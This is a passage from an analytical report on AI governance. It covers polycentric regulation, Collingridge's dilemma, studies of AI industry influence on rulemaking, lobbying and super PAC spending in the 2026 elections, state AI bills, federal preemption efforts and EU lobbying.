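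Cihon and colleagues think a well-designed central body could be beneficial, but warn that a bad one, once locked in, could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They reach no general verdict on centralisation, and in the meantime would monitor whether existing institutions contradict each other, cooperate and fill gaps. They chose cases that illustrate each trade-off well, so we can't use those cases to estimate how often central bodies turn out slow or brittle.

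### The case for many centres

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who won a Nobel prize in economics in 2009, went further and argued that many independent authorities can work better than one. She called this arrangement polycentric. The idea arose in the 1950s and 1960s, when critics thought the many small governments of American cities were chaotic and should be merged.

In *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* (2010), Ostrom recalls that when she and her colleagues examined such places, they found that Californian water agencies, public and private, had worked out productive arrangements without a clear hierarchy. They also compared police departments that served similar neighbourhoods in the same metropolitan area, and never found a large department that gave residents better direct service than the smaller ones. A further study of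 80 metropolitan areas found that departments rarely duplicated a service to the same residents, and that the most efficient departments produced more with their resources in areas with many departments than in areas with few.

Ostrom's explanation is that local authorities know local conditions, try different solutions, learn from one another's mistakes and watch each other. Larger authorities still have tasks in her scheme, such as dealing with local tyrants and those who won't contribute, and paying for major research.

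She also disputed the behavioural theory behind the payoff table that nobody will bear a cost for the common good unless an outside authority makes them. Field studies and laboratory experiments found plenty of free riding, but also a surprising number of small and medium-sized groups that cooperated anyway. These groups tended to succeed where people could earn a reputation for keeping their word and believed that most others were complying. Ostrom argues in *A polycentric approach for coping with climate change* that a policy adopted only at the global level is unlikely to create enough trust for people to cooperate.

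A government can also benefit from acting alone. When London charged drivers to enter the city centre, it got faster traffic as well as lower carbon emissions. If strict AI rules brought country A more than $10 billion of benefits that did not depend on B, such as less fraud against its own citizens, A would keep those rules even in the original table, with no penalty or treaty. Ostrom accepted that climate change eventually needs a treaty, but thought that doing nothing until one is agreed exposes everyone to the greatest risk. Her argument implies that a state or country should adopt a sensible AI reporting or testing rule now, which others can copy if it works.

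Ostrom acknowledges the weaknesses. Limits on emissions in Europe may have pushed some production to countries without limits. Checking can also be poor when many private parties do it. She cites a review of 93 randomly chosen projects that earned credits for cutting emissions. In most cases, the consultants who validated the projects lacked the necessary knowledge and spent only a few hours on each. Relying on private auditors of AI could lead to the same problem.

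Even the police findings have met with some doubt. *Re-Evaluating Community Policing in a Polycentric System* (2016) reports that community policing, which drew support from Ostrom's work, has generally been ineffective where governments adopted it widely, which it attributes to strategic behaviour between the federal, state and local levels. This suggests that the levels of a polycentric system can interfere with each other, though it does not overturn her comparison of large and small departments.

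A more basic difficulty in applying her work to AI is that a bad police department mainly harms the people it serves, while a dangerous model released under one country's lax rules could harm people everywhere, however good the rules are elsewhere. Having many centres therefore looks most promising for harms that stay local and for finding out which rules work, and weakest where a single exception is enough to cause a disaster.

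### Why rules come late

In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge described why regulation is hard to time. Early in a technology's life, governments can easily control it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Later they know more, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

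A technology becomes harder to control as other things come to depend on it. A hospital that adopts an AI system may redesign its records, train its staff and cut jobs to fit the system. A rule that would have meant a little extra work for the developer at the start would now disrupt the whole hospital, and more people have a reason to oppose it.

Collingridge didn't think better prediction would solve this. He advised governments to prefer decisions whose mistakes they could discover quickly and undo cheaply. He also wanted them to keep several technical options open, and thought that many small units allowed more flexibility than a few large, expensive ones. By that standard, the present structure of frontier AI, with a few companies and enormous data centres, is poor.

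His dilemma would arise even if technology and law moved at the same speed. The legal scholar Gary Marchant focuses on the difference in their speeds, known as the pacing problem. In his chapter *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), he argues that technology is accelerating while legislatures, agencies and courts are, if anything, slowing down. Some technologies then come under obsolete rules and others under none. Andrew Askland's introduction to the same volume, Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), compares a typical rule on information technology to a snapshot of something moving away.

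If a capability doubles every D months and a rule takes L months to arrive, the capability grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) in that time. For example, if the capability doubles every six months (D = 6) and the rule takes five years (L = 60), the capability doubles ten times and is 1,024 times as great when the rule arrives.

| Doubling time | Growth during a 1-year delay | Growth during a 2-year delay | Growth during a 5-year delay |
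|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8-fold | 64-fold | 32,768-fold |
| 6 months | 4-fold | 16-fold | 1,024-fold |
| 12 months | 2-fold | 4-fold | 32-fold |

Growth during the delay is very sensitive to both the doubling time and the length of the delay. With a doubling time of six months, cutting the delay from 60 months to 30 reduces the growth from about 1,000-fold to 32-fold. A legislature that is only slow by its usual standards can therefore act far too late for AI.

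The formula, however, assumes steady doubling and applies only to something measurable, such as the computing power used in training or the length of task that a model can complete. A thousandfold increase in computing power need not make a model a thousand times as dangerous. A model may also become dangerous suddenly, for example when it first manages the last difficult step of a cyberattack. Delay does less damage to rules that don't depend on how capable a model is, such as a duty to report serious accidents.

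### Acting early or waiting

Collingridge's dilemma has two defensible answers. One is to wait, because early rules are guesses and the bad ones persist. The history of international institutions supports this to some extent: Raustiala and Victor found that early arrangements constrain later ones, as did Cihon and colleagues. A government that had written detailed rules for the AI of ten years ago would probably have regulated the wrong things, and companies that had paid to comply might have opposed changing those rules.

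The other answer is that the evidence may come too late. Waiting makes sense if the harm in the meantime is small or reversible and the government will learn something. Neither is guaranteed with AI. The first clear evidence that a model can help someone build a biological weapon might be an attack. A government that waits without requiring developers to disclose what they know may learn little.

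The choice depends partly on how easily the government can undo a mistake. Suppose decisive evidence about a danger will arrive in a year. A rule adopted now would cost $2 billion a year and take two more years to repeal if the evidence showed it to be pointless, so acting early could waste up to $6 billion. If the rule would prevent a $200 billion disaster, it is worth having whenever the chance of that disaster before the evidence arrives is above 3 percent. If the rule expired automatically after one year, it could waste at most $2 billion, and the threshold would fall to 1 percent. The fear of locking in mistakes is therefore a better argument for expiry dates and regular reviews than for having no rule.

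People who favour waiting for evidence also have to account for the delay between the evidence and the rule. A government that could act within three months of a clear warning could reasonably wait for one. But if it needed five years, a capability that doubles every six months would have grown about a thousandfold before it acted. A legislature can shorten that delay without deciding now how strict the rules should be, for instance by giving an agency the staff and legal powers it would need in an emergency.

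## Interviews, news reports and public comments as evidence of industry influence

Three groups of researchers have looked for evidence of how AI companies try to influence rules and whether they succeed, which theory alone can't establish. One group interviewed policy experts, another studied news articles, and the third studied the written comments that organisations send to American agencies. Their findings seem to conflict at first. The interviews and articles contain many accounts of industry influence, while the comments give little support to one well-known theory of how it works.

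### Channels of influence that experts describe

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, along with one current and one former congressional staffer. They approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Each interviewee saw a table of possible channels of influence, could add others, and said which mattered most in AI policy at the time. Six channels came up most often:

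| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (influencing which problems and remedies officials consider) | 15 | Companies argue that regulation would cost the United States an AI race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists meet officials privately or at salon dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund university laboratories and so affect what they study |
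| Information management (choosing which facts to release) | 9 | OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Politicians echo technology executives because they want to be close to them |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies pay for sponsored articles and host events with news outlets |

Companies can set the policy agenda without saying anything false. A former congressional staffer described companies drawing legislators into technical detail, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. An AI ethics researcher complained that companies treat demographic diversity in generated text and images as the main measure of ethics, which leaves out effects on jobs and inequality. Several experts also saw companies' own safety policies as an attempt to set the default that lawmakers would later copy.

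Only one interviewee mentioned information overload, the problem Wagner describes in which officials are flooded with material. The interviewee's example was the large number of industry comments on a federal risk-management framework for AI. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One, an economist, thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. The other thought AI developers were not trying to affect competition because their products were not yet commercially successful, which may no longer be true.

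Companies influence academic research partly through computing power. University researchers often need a company's computers to study large models, which gives them a reason to choose questions that are useful to the company. A company can also gain influence without changing anyone's opinions if it promotes academics who already agree with it, for instance by endowing their professorships. One interviewee recalled asking a small group of corporate critics at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, how many had ever been affiliated with Google's DeepMind, and a large percentage had.

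*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists FAccT and the AI ethics conference AIES among the academic meetings that large technology companies sponsor. But FAccT accepted that paper, and AIES published the one by Wei and colleagues. Sponsorship evidently doesn't keep criticism out, though it could still affect which questions researchers take up.

Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of the *New York Times*' AI coverage in which 67 percent of quotations came from technology companies and 6 percent from civil society. This is good evidence that companies have access to the press, but weaker evidence that coverage favours them, because a reporter may quote a company to criticise it, and two of the interviewees pointed out that some outlets are very hostile to the industry.

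The table shows the number of interviews in which each channel came up as important. It doesn't measure how far any channel changed policy, and showing people a prepared list may have prompted some of their answers. Carpenter and Moss also require evidence of intent before diagnosing capture, and the study has no inside account of what the companies intended because it interviewed no one from the developers.

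The interviews also took place before the United States, Britain or the EU was enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI. That may explain why the experts disagreed about the "revolving door", the movement of people between government and industry. Two mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister who became involved with the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption from the EU's AI Act that would have helped Mistral. Others saw no major problem yet. One expected the problem to grow once rules existed, because companies would compete to hire the people who had written them.

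### Tactics in the news

For the study by Birhane and colleagues, seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to discuss news stories about AI regulation. The team sorted the conduct it found in those stories and in earlier research into 27 patterns, which fall into five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting roles, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence on knowledge and public debate. Two researchers then separately read each of 100 articles, labelled the patterns they saw and copied out the supporting passages. They discussed every disagreement and dropped any label that one of them still thought poorly supported.

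They found 249 instances, and no capture pattern in 11 of the articles. Attempts to influence knowledge and debate were the most frequent category, followed by evasion of the law, such as ignoring copyright or privacy rules or interpreting them in a self-serving way. Almost half the articles contained an argument justifying such conduct. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15.

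These frequencies depend heavily on which articles the researchers chose. They drew 25 at random from a set they had collected because the articles dealt with capture. The other 75 are Reuters stories from the months around the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. To select them, the researchers searched Google News, kept Reuters stories whose titles contained words such as "openai", "musk" or "antitrust", removed irrelevant ones by hand and sampled from the remaining 181. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from their own collection but only 3 percent of the Reuters stories. This is probably because a news agency covering a summit seldom sees the lobbying, since companies surely didn't lobby less around the summits.

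The coding is also quite subjective. On the first reading, the two coders marked exactly the same patterns in 21 of the 100 articles, overlapped partly in 44 and agreed on nothing in 35. For example, one coder counted a partnership between Mistral and a German defence start-up as economic coercion of the government, and the other did not. They removed the label after deciding that coercion requires an explicit threat. The coders settled on a single list through discussions like this, but another team could easily have produced a different one.

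Several of the patterns also do not closely fit Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. A company that ignores copyright law has broken a rule, not changed it in its favour. A minister who repeats that regulation harms innovation may have reached that view independently. The total of 249 is best read as a count of reported conduct that could contribute to capture. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and that their results can't link the patterns to regulatory outcomes. Their advice that policymakers treat the situation as an emergency goes well beyond what the coding supports. Their findings about named people are more solid. They identified ten prominent revolving-door cases, and in four of them an official held a stake in a company while in public office.

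### Evidence in public comments

If companies capture agencies by overwhelming them with technical material, the companies' formal comments are an obvious place to look for evidence. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 13,698 comments from 40 federal dockets on AI. A docket is the public file for a proposed rule or a request for information. They discarded duplicates, appended reports and comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals. After checking a language model's accuracy against documents they had annotated by hand, they used it to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664 comments.

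They then estimated how many sources each kind of commenter cites in a comment of the same length:

| Commenter | Citations relative to a business |
|---|---|
| University | 2.40 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 |
| Government body | 2.15 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 |
| Business | 1.00 |
| Individual | 0.62 |

By this estimate, a business comment of typical length contains about four citations, compared with nearly ten in a university comment. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which mostly cited websites. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

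The word "alone" matters, and even the narrower claim needs some care. Trade associations speak for companies, and they cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did, so a company may leave the documentation to its association. The comparison also holds length constant, but Wagner was concerned about the total amount that agency staff have to read. The facts an agency most depends on a developer to supply, such as unpublished test results, need no citation. Tran and colleagues have shown only that businesses don't cite more outside evidence than other groups do in comments of the same length.

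Tran and colleagues had also expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters did, as food companies had done in an earlier study of public health consultations. About half of the business comments cited the company's own work, but the differences between types of commenter were not statistically reliable. Just 38 of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis made 55 percent of all self-citations. Of those 38, 13 were civil society organisations and ten were businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest that the risk of information capture through comments comes from this small group rather than from industry as a whole.

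An exploratory result was less favorable to businesses, whose citations of their own research were 64 percent preprints (papers that had not yet passed peer review), compared with 38.5 percent for universities. The business figure comes from only 117 citations, and preprints are normal in AI research, so Tran and colleagues suggest the result as a topic for further study.

AI dockets may also draw unusually broad participation. Businesses wrote 709 of the 2,664 comments, a little over a quarter. According to *Representative Rulemaking* (Rossi and Stack, 2023), industry voices dominate most American rulemakings, and in many, no citizen or public interest group takes part. A future rule on an obscure detail of model testing might attract far fewer universities and campaigners than these early, general requests for views on AI.

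### What agencies do with the comments

Even a well-documented comment has no influence unless the agency acts on it. Tran and colleagues couldn't test whether agencies did, because many of the dockets they studied have not led to a regulation. They discuss Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), a study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. Love found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups. In Love's view, they do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping their freedom to decide.

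An agency may therefore discuss a company's comment at length without giving way to it. A change in a rule's text doesn't prove influence either, as research on the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suggests. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) split EPA rules into some 12,000 separate obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty, and matched comments to them. The agency revised 69 percent of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed and 51.5 percent of the rest. But when obligations within the same rulemaking were compared, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance, and most of the revisions were to obligations that no commenter had mentioned. The EPA plainly had other reasons for revising its rules, and it is impossible to tell from the comment file whether private conversations were among them.

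By contrast, Tran and colleagues review several studies in which well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. In a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. It is still unclear whether comments influence AI rules.

### How all three studies can be right

Suppose an agency plans to make developers test their models every three months. Before it publishes a draft, an executive persuades a senior official over dinner that once a year is enough. The company then submits a short comment supporting the draft, and its chief executive tells Reuters that the country needs safety without red tape. Each of the studies could correctly observe part of this. An expert who had heard about the dinner could describe it to Wei and colleagues. Birhane and colleagues would record the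 remark about red tape, Tran and colleagues would find a business comment with few citations, and Love would find a rule that didn't change after the comments arrived.

Now suppose the official had already settled on annual tests because quarterly ones cost too much. The dinner, the remark and the comment would look the same, but the company would have changed nothing. The three studies measure perceived influence, reported tactics and formal submissions, but none of them shows what rule officials would have written without the industry. Dated drafts from before and after a meeting would come closer to showing this. They would be most useful from the earliest stage of a law, before any public proposal. One of the experts interviewed thought this stage was potentially the most important.

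### Industry as a source of technical knowledge

Companies can fairly reply that officials need to talk to them. An agency that ignored what developers know about their unreleased models, or about the cost of a proposed test, would write worse rules. If engineers persuade officials to drop a test because it doesn't measure the danger, the industry has influenced the rule and the public is better off. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation inevitable and desirable, and their study excluded influence that benefits the public.

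This is a good reason not to treat a list of meetings as proof of capture. But the meetings still carry a risk, because a company that is the only source of a fact can decide whether to share it. The former congressional staffer described a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. They gave Congress a mixture of useful information and points that suited their employer, and a legislator without expertise in the subject would struggle to tell the two apart.

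The public comments suggest that this dependence has limits. Universities and civil society organisations already give agencies plenty of published research, so officials need the companies mainly for facts that nobody else has. An agency can safely rely on those facts only if it can check them, for example by running its own tests on the model.

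## Lobbying, campaign money and the fate of AI bills

American companies must report what they spend lobbying the federal government, and political committees must report what they spend on federal elections. Finding out whether the money changed anything requires comparing these filings with election results and successive versions of bills.

### Federal lobbying

OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, OpenAI reported spending $3.75 million and Anthropic $5.64 million. These totals combine $2.22 million and $3.53 million for the first half of the year, from PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), with $1.53 million and $2.11 million for July to September, from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Three years earlier, when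 Anthropic had just registered to lobby, Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) put its quarterly spending at $50,000 or more.

The older technology companies spend far more. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent $50.9 million in 2025, according to WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*. OpenAI and Nvidia account for less than $10 million of this, so most of it came from Meta and Alphabet, which also lobby on privacy, competition and children's online safety. The filings do not show how much of their spending concerned AI.

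The third-quarter lobbying filings of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia add up to $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, puts their spending for the quarter at $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia using the tax code's definition of lobbying while the other two use the one in the lobbying law.

The filings also list the subjects a company lobbied on but not its position. OpenAI reported contacts about security evaluations of its most advanced models, and it could have been asking for more of them or for fewer. AI money in elections has gone to both sides of the regulation debate, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, complained after the third-quarter filings that "all the money" was on the side of no regulation.

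### Two opposed networks

A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on federal elections. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court's 2010 Citizens United decision made these committees possible. A super PAC may not give money to a candidate or plan its advertising with the candidate's campaign. It must name its donors, but a donor can be a nonprofit that keeps its own donors secret.

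Leading the Future, the first large AI super PAC, started in August 2025. Its main funders are Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife Anna. OpenAI says it is independent of the group. Leading the Future wants a single national AI framework instead of differing state laws. It passes money to two other super PACs, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. These two groups buy most of the advertising. One of Leading the Future's two leaders is also a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. In 2024, Fairshake showed how an industry could reward friendly candidates in both parties and punish a few opponents.

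The rival network, Public First, supports stricter rules and opposes overriding state laws without a strong federal replacement. It consists of a nonprofit, Public First Action, and three super PACs. Anthropic (2026) has given the nonprofit $40 million on the condition that it not use the money to influence any candidate's election. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported the restriction after many news outlets had assumed that the first $20 million would pay for campaign advertising. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave one of the super PACs $1 million of his own money, which it can spend on campaigns.

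The restriction may matter less than it appears to, because a nonprofit of this type can spend money on elections as long as that is not its primary activity, which usually means less than half of its spending. If Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it can spend almost as much of other donors' money on elections. It is accurate to call the nonprofit "Anthropic-funded", but Anthropic's money supports the network's advertisements only indirectly.

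Published totals for AI election money differ widely, mainly because they count different things. By July 2026 the two networks said they had raised more than $200 million between them, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits, whether or not the recipients have spent the money. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April a figure of $140 million from Leading the Future, which is the total it says its whole network has raised.

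Spending totals are lower. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. Leading the Future's share was $27.4 million, according to a TechCrunch count cited in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Across the midterms, NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First spent $63 million, the latter by the group's own account. Adding up each committee's receipts would count some money twice. For instance, Leading the Future moved $20 million to its two affiliates in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

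### The Alex Bores primary

The networks spent the most on the race for New York's 12th congressional district, a Manhattan seat so Democratic that the party's primary normally decides it. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act on AI safety, entered the race in October 2025. Leading the Future made him its first target the next month. One early advertisement warned of a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules, and others attacked him for having worked at the data company Palantir.

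The attacks drew in money from the other side. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* breaks down the outside spending:

| Spender | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future's network | Over $8 million | Against Bores |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC (part of Public First) | Over $13 million | For Bores |
| You Can Push Back (funded by crypto executive Chris Larsen) | $3.3 million | For Bores |
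| DREAM NYC (backed by AI workers and people with ties to AI safety groups) | $2.5 million | For Bores |
| Michael Bloomberg, former mayor | At least $10 million | For Micah Lasher |

Bores lost on June 23, 2026, with about 35 percent of the vote to Lasher's 39 percent.

Accounts of the spending differ. Sledge counts only the two main networks and gives a total of $21.3 million, while Transformer also includes Larsen's group and DREAM NYC and gives more than $27 million. Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is "the Fight of Our Time"* also gives $27 million but describes much of the super PAC money as funding attacks on Bores, although more than twice as much AI money supported him as opposed him. If Bloomberg's money is included, the two sides were nearly even, with about $18 million spent against Bores or for Lasher and $19 million for Bores.

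Leading the Future's target lost, but the group's spending may not have been the reason. Lasher, the winner, already had the support of the governor, Kathy Hochul, and of Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman he had once worked for. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and in his victory speech he promised not to take his cues from either AI company, so the $8 million did little to secure a friendlier congressman, if that was the aim.

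Some people who favour stricter rules think the attacks helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Axios in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future intervened. Bores's chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi was 10 percent at that point and 31 percent the day before the vote. But Lasher's chance also rose, from 61 to 68 percent, as other candidates faded. Bores had also received millions of dollars of support by then, and no one can separate its effect from that of the attacks.

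Molly White, who tracks technology companies' political spending, thinks the campaign against Bores was mainly meant to warn other politicians against challenging the industry. Fairshake apparently had the same purpose when it spent more than $40 million in 2024 to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. The campaign against Bores also lost the super PAC behind it support from two donors. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after protests from OpenAI employees, and Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic funder, said he would not give again.

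### The November 2026 midterms

Both networks spent most of their money in the primaries. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge. Of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 had won and two were in undecided races when NDTV Profit reported the results. Public First's candidates won ten of 17 races.

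These rates are almost useless as a measure of influence, because Leading the Future gave widely to candidates in safe seats. A committee that backed 40 certain winners and eight candidates with even odds would expect 44 victories out of 48 even if its spending changed no votes. Primary results are also poor evidence of influence. Al Olszewski, who lost a Republican primary in Montana after a Leading the Future affiliate spent $877,000 on his opponent, said the money had crushed him. He lost by 30 points, though, and advertising alone seldom makes that much difference.

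The contested races are more informative, and most of Leading the Future's candidates lost them. The largest sum went to supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Reports of the industry's spending on her range from over $2 million to $4.8 million. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler explain in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that the lower figure covers American Mission alone, while the higher one adds a new super PAC, Building the Future. Graham lost in a state that Donald Trump had carried by 18 points. American Mission also spent more than $500,000 on each of two Republican House candidates who lost.

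Public First overstated the results when it called them "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. Democrats won both houses of Congress in a national swing that defeated many Republicans whom no AI group had helped, and several Republicans backed by Public First lost too. Still, 56 percent of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers were a major or crucial factor in their choice. This suggests the industry was spending against public opinion, but it doesn't show how many votes the spending changed.

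Another difficulty is that donors often support politicians who already agree with them. Senator Marsha Blackburn led the effort to strip a ban on state AI laws from a federal bill in July 2025. The following February, Public First Action announced advertisements supporting her campaign for governor of Tennessee (Birnbaum, *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*). The advertisements came after the vote, so they can't explain it, but someone who saw only donations and voting records without dates might conclude that they did.

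Campaign money also doesn't guarantee agreement. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. A better test of influence would be whether legislators who receive AI money change their positions more than similar legislators who don't. Nobody can yet run that test on the midterm money because the new Congress has not met.

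The industry may need less influence than these results suggest. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Democrats will have 56, so supporters of a strict AI law must win over at least four Republicans even if every Democrat agrees. The industry could block the law by keeping 41 senators opposed. Leading the Future's spokesman made much the same point after the election.

### State bills from first text to outcome

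AI companies took opposing positions on **California's SB 1047**, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. Early versions would have created a new state agency for frontier models and let the attorney general seek penalties for unsafe practices before any harm occurred. Anthropic wrote in July that it would support the bill if legislators dropped the agency and limited that power. They did both in August, and Anthropic then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI still opposed the bill, arguing that such rules should be federal. Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz also opposed it.

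Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September. He objected that the bill chose which models to cover by their size and cost, so it would miss smaller models used in dangerous settings. The August changes are good evidence of influence, because a company made specific written requests and legislators adopted most of them. The veto is weaker evidence, because Newsom's stated reason was reasonable and people outside the industry shared it. Wiener won a seat in Congress in November 2026 with Public First's help.

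New York's RAISE Act passed the legislature in June 2025. According to *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025), that version required developers to publish safety plans and disclose serious incidents, and prohibited the release of "high-risk models". Governor Hochul insisted on changes before signing it in December. CNBC reports that the changes weakened the reporting duties and reduced the penalties, bringing the law closer to California's SB 53. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million.

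Leading the Future supported the final law but spent $8 million against its sponsor, largely because he had wanted the stricter version. Think Big's first advertisements against Bores, which cost $118,350, ran shortly before news emerged that Hochul was considering a weaker text, and this timing suggests that they may have influenced her. But the advertisements targeted a congressional candidate, and Hochul had a plausible reason of her own to match California, since developers would then face similar rules in both states. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, the policy moved toward the industry's position and the industry acted to bring this about, but there is no proof that its actions caused the move.

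**Colorado's AI Act** of 2024 required companies that develop or use AI for decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it with open reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect. Technology companies and investors also wanted it narrowed, while consumer and labour groups defended it. Legislators failed to agree on a revision in 2025 and postponed the act from February to June 2026. In May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower law, so the original duties never applied. Industry pressure probably contributed, but the governor had doubts from the start, and by the end the federal government was also threatening the law.

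### The campaign to override state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Several large technology companies favoured the ban, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed it. A Senate version tied the ban to federal broadband money. Senator Marsha Blackburn negotiated a shorter ban with its main sponsor, Ted Cruz, then abandoned the compromise and moved to remove the provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so on July 1.

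The 99 votes for removal overstate the opposition to preemption, since Cruz himself voted that way once the provision had clearly lost. Still, the industry's most valuable request failed in a Congress controlled by the party more sympathetic to the industry.

Supporters of preempting state AI laws tried again in the autumn with the annual defence bill and failed. Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. An executive order can't override state law, so this one relied on pressure. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered burdensome. Agencies were to look for ways to withhold some federal money from states with such laws. The order criticised Colorado's act by name and asked the president's advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt state rules.

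**Utah's HB 286**, a bill by Republican representative Doug Fiefia, would have required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and, for some chatbots, child protection plans. A House committee approved it without dissent. On February 12, 2026, a White House office wrote to the state Senate's leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and thought it "unfixable", as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. The bill then died in the Senate.

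Of these cases, Utah's has the clearest record of outside pressure followed by defeat, but the pressure came from the White House, and the letter does not show whether any company asked for it. Fiefia still won the June primary for a state Senate seat, taking 69.5 percent of the vote against a sitting senator after campaigning against AI super PAC money.

The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft, proposed a three-year freeze on state AI laws. In June 2026, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it. House Republican leader Steve Scalise still told CNBC that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do". Democrats are taking over both houses of Congress, so the revised FRONTIER Act's minimum standards, which would leave stricter state laws in place, now look more likely than the standards Leading the Future's funders have sought, which states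 could not exceed.

### Lobbying in Brussels

The journalist Billy Perrigo obtained European Commission documents showing OpenAI's requests and described them in the *Time* article *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023). In 2022, while its chief executive was publicly calling for regulation, OpenAI told officials that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not count as high-risk in themselves. The draft that the European Parliament approved in 2023 did not classify them as inherently high-risk, and it included several other changes that OpenAI had suggested.

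Later lobbying had less success. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct, without sanctions at first. The French company Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha had pressed their governments for lighter rules. The final EU AI Act still put binding duties on these developers, with extra duties for the most powerful models.

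Companies have a more regular role in writing the technical standards that support the act. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in *Bias Baked In* (2025) that 55 percent of the 143 members of the responsible CEN and CENELEC committee came from companies or consultancies.

That is a majority, but it does not amount to control. Consultants may have clients with differing interests, large and small companies often disagree, and national standards bodies cast the formal votes. The share also doesn't show whose wording survived. Finding that out would require comparing successive drafts with the members' written comments, which the standards bodies do not normally publish.

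## Scoring AI companies against their own promises

Much of the governance of frontier AI now consists of companies' promises about their own conduct. These promises are easier to study than lobbying because the text is public and anyone can compare it with what the company later says it did.

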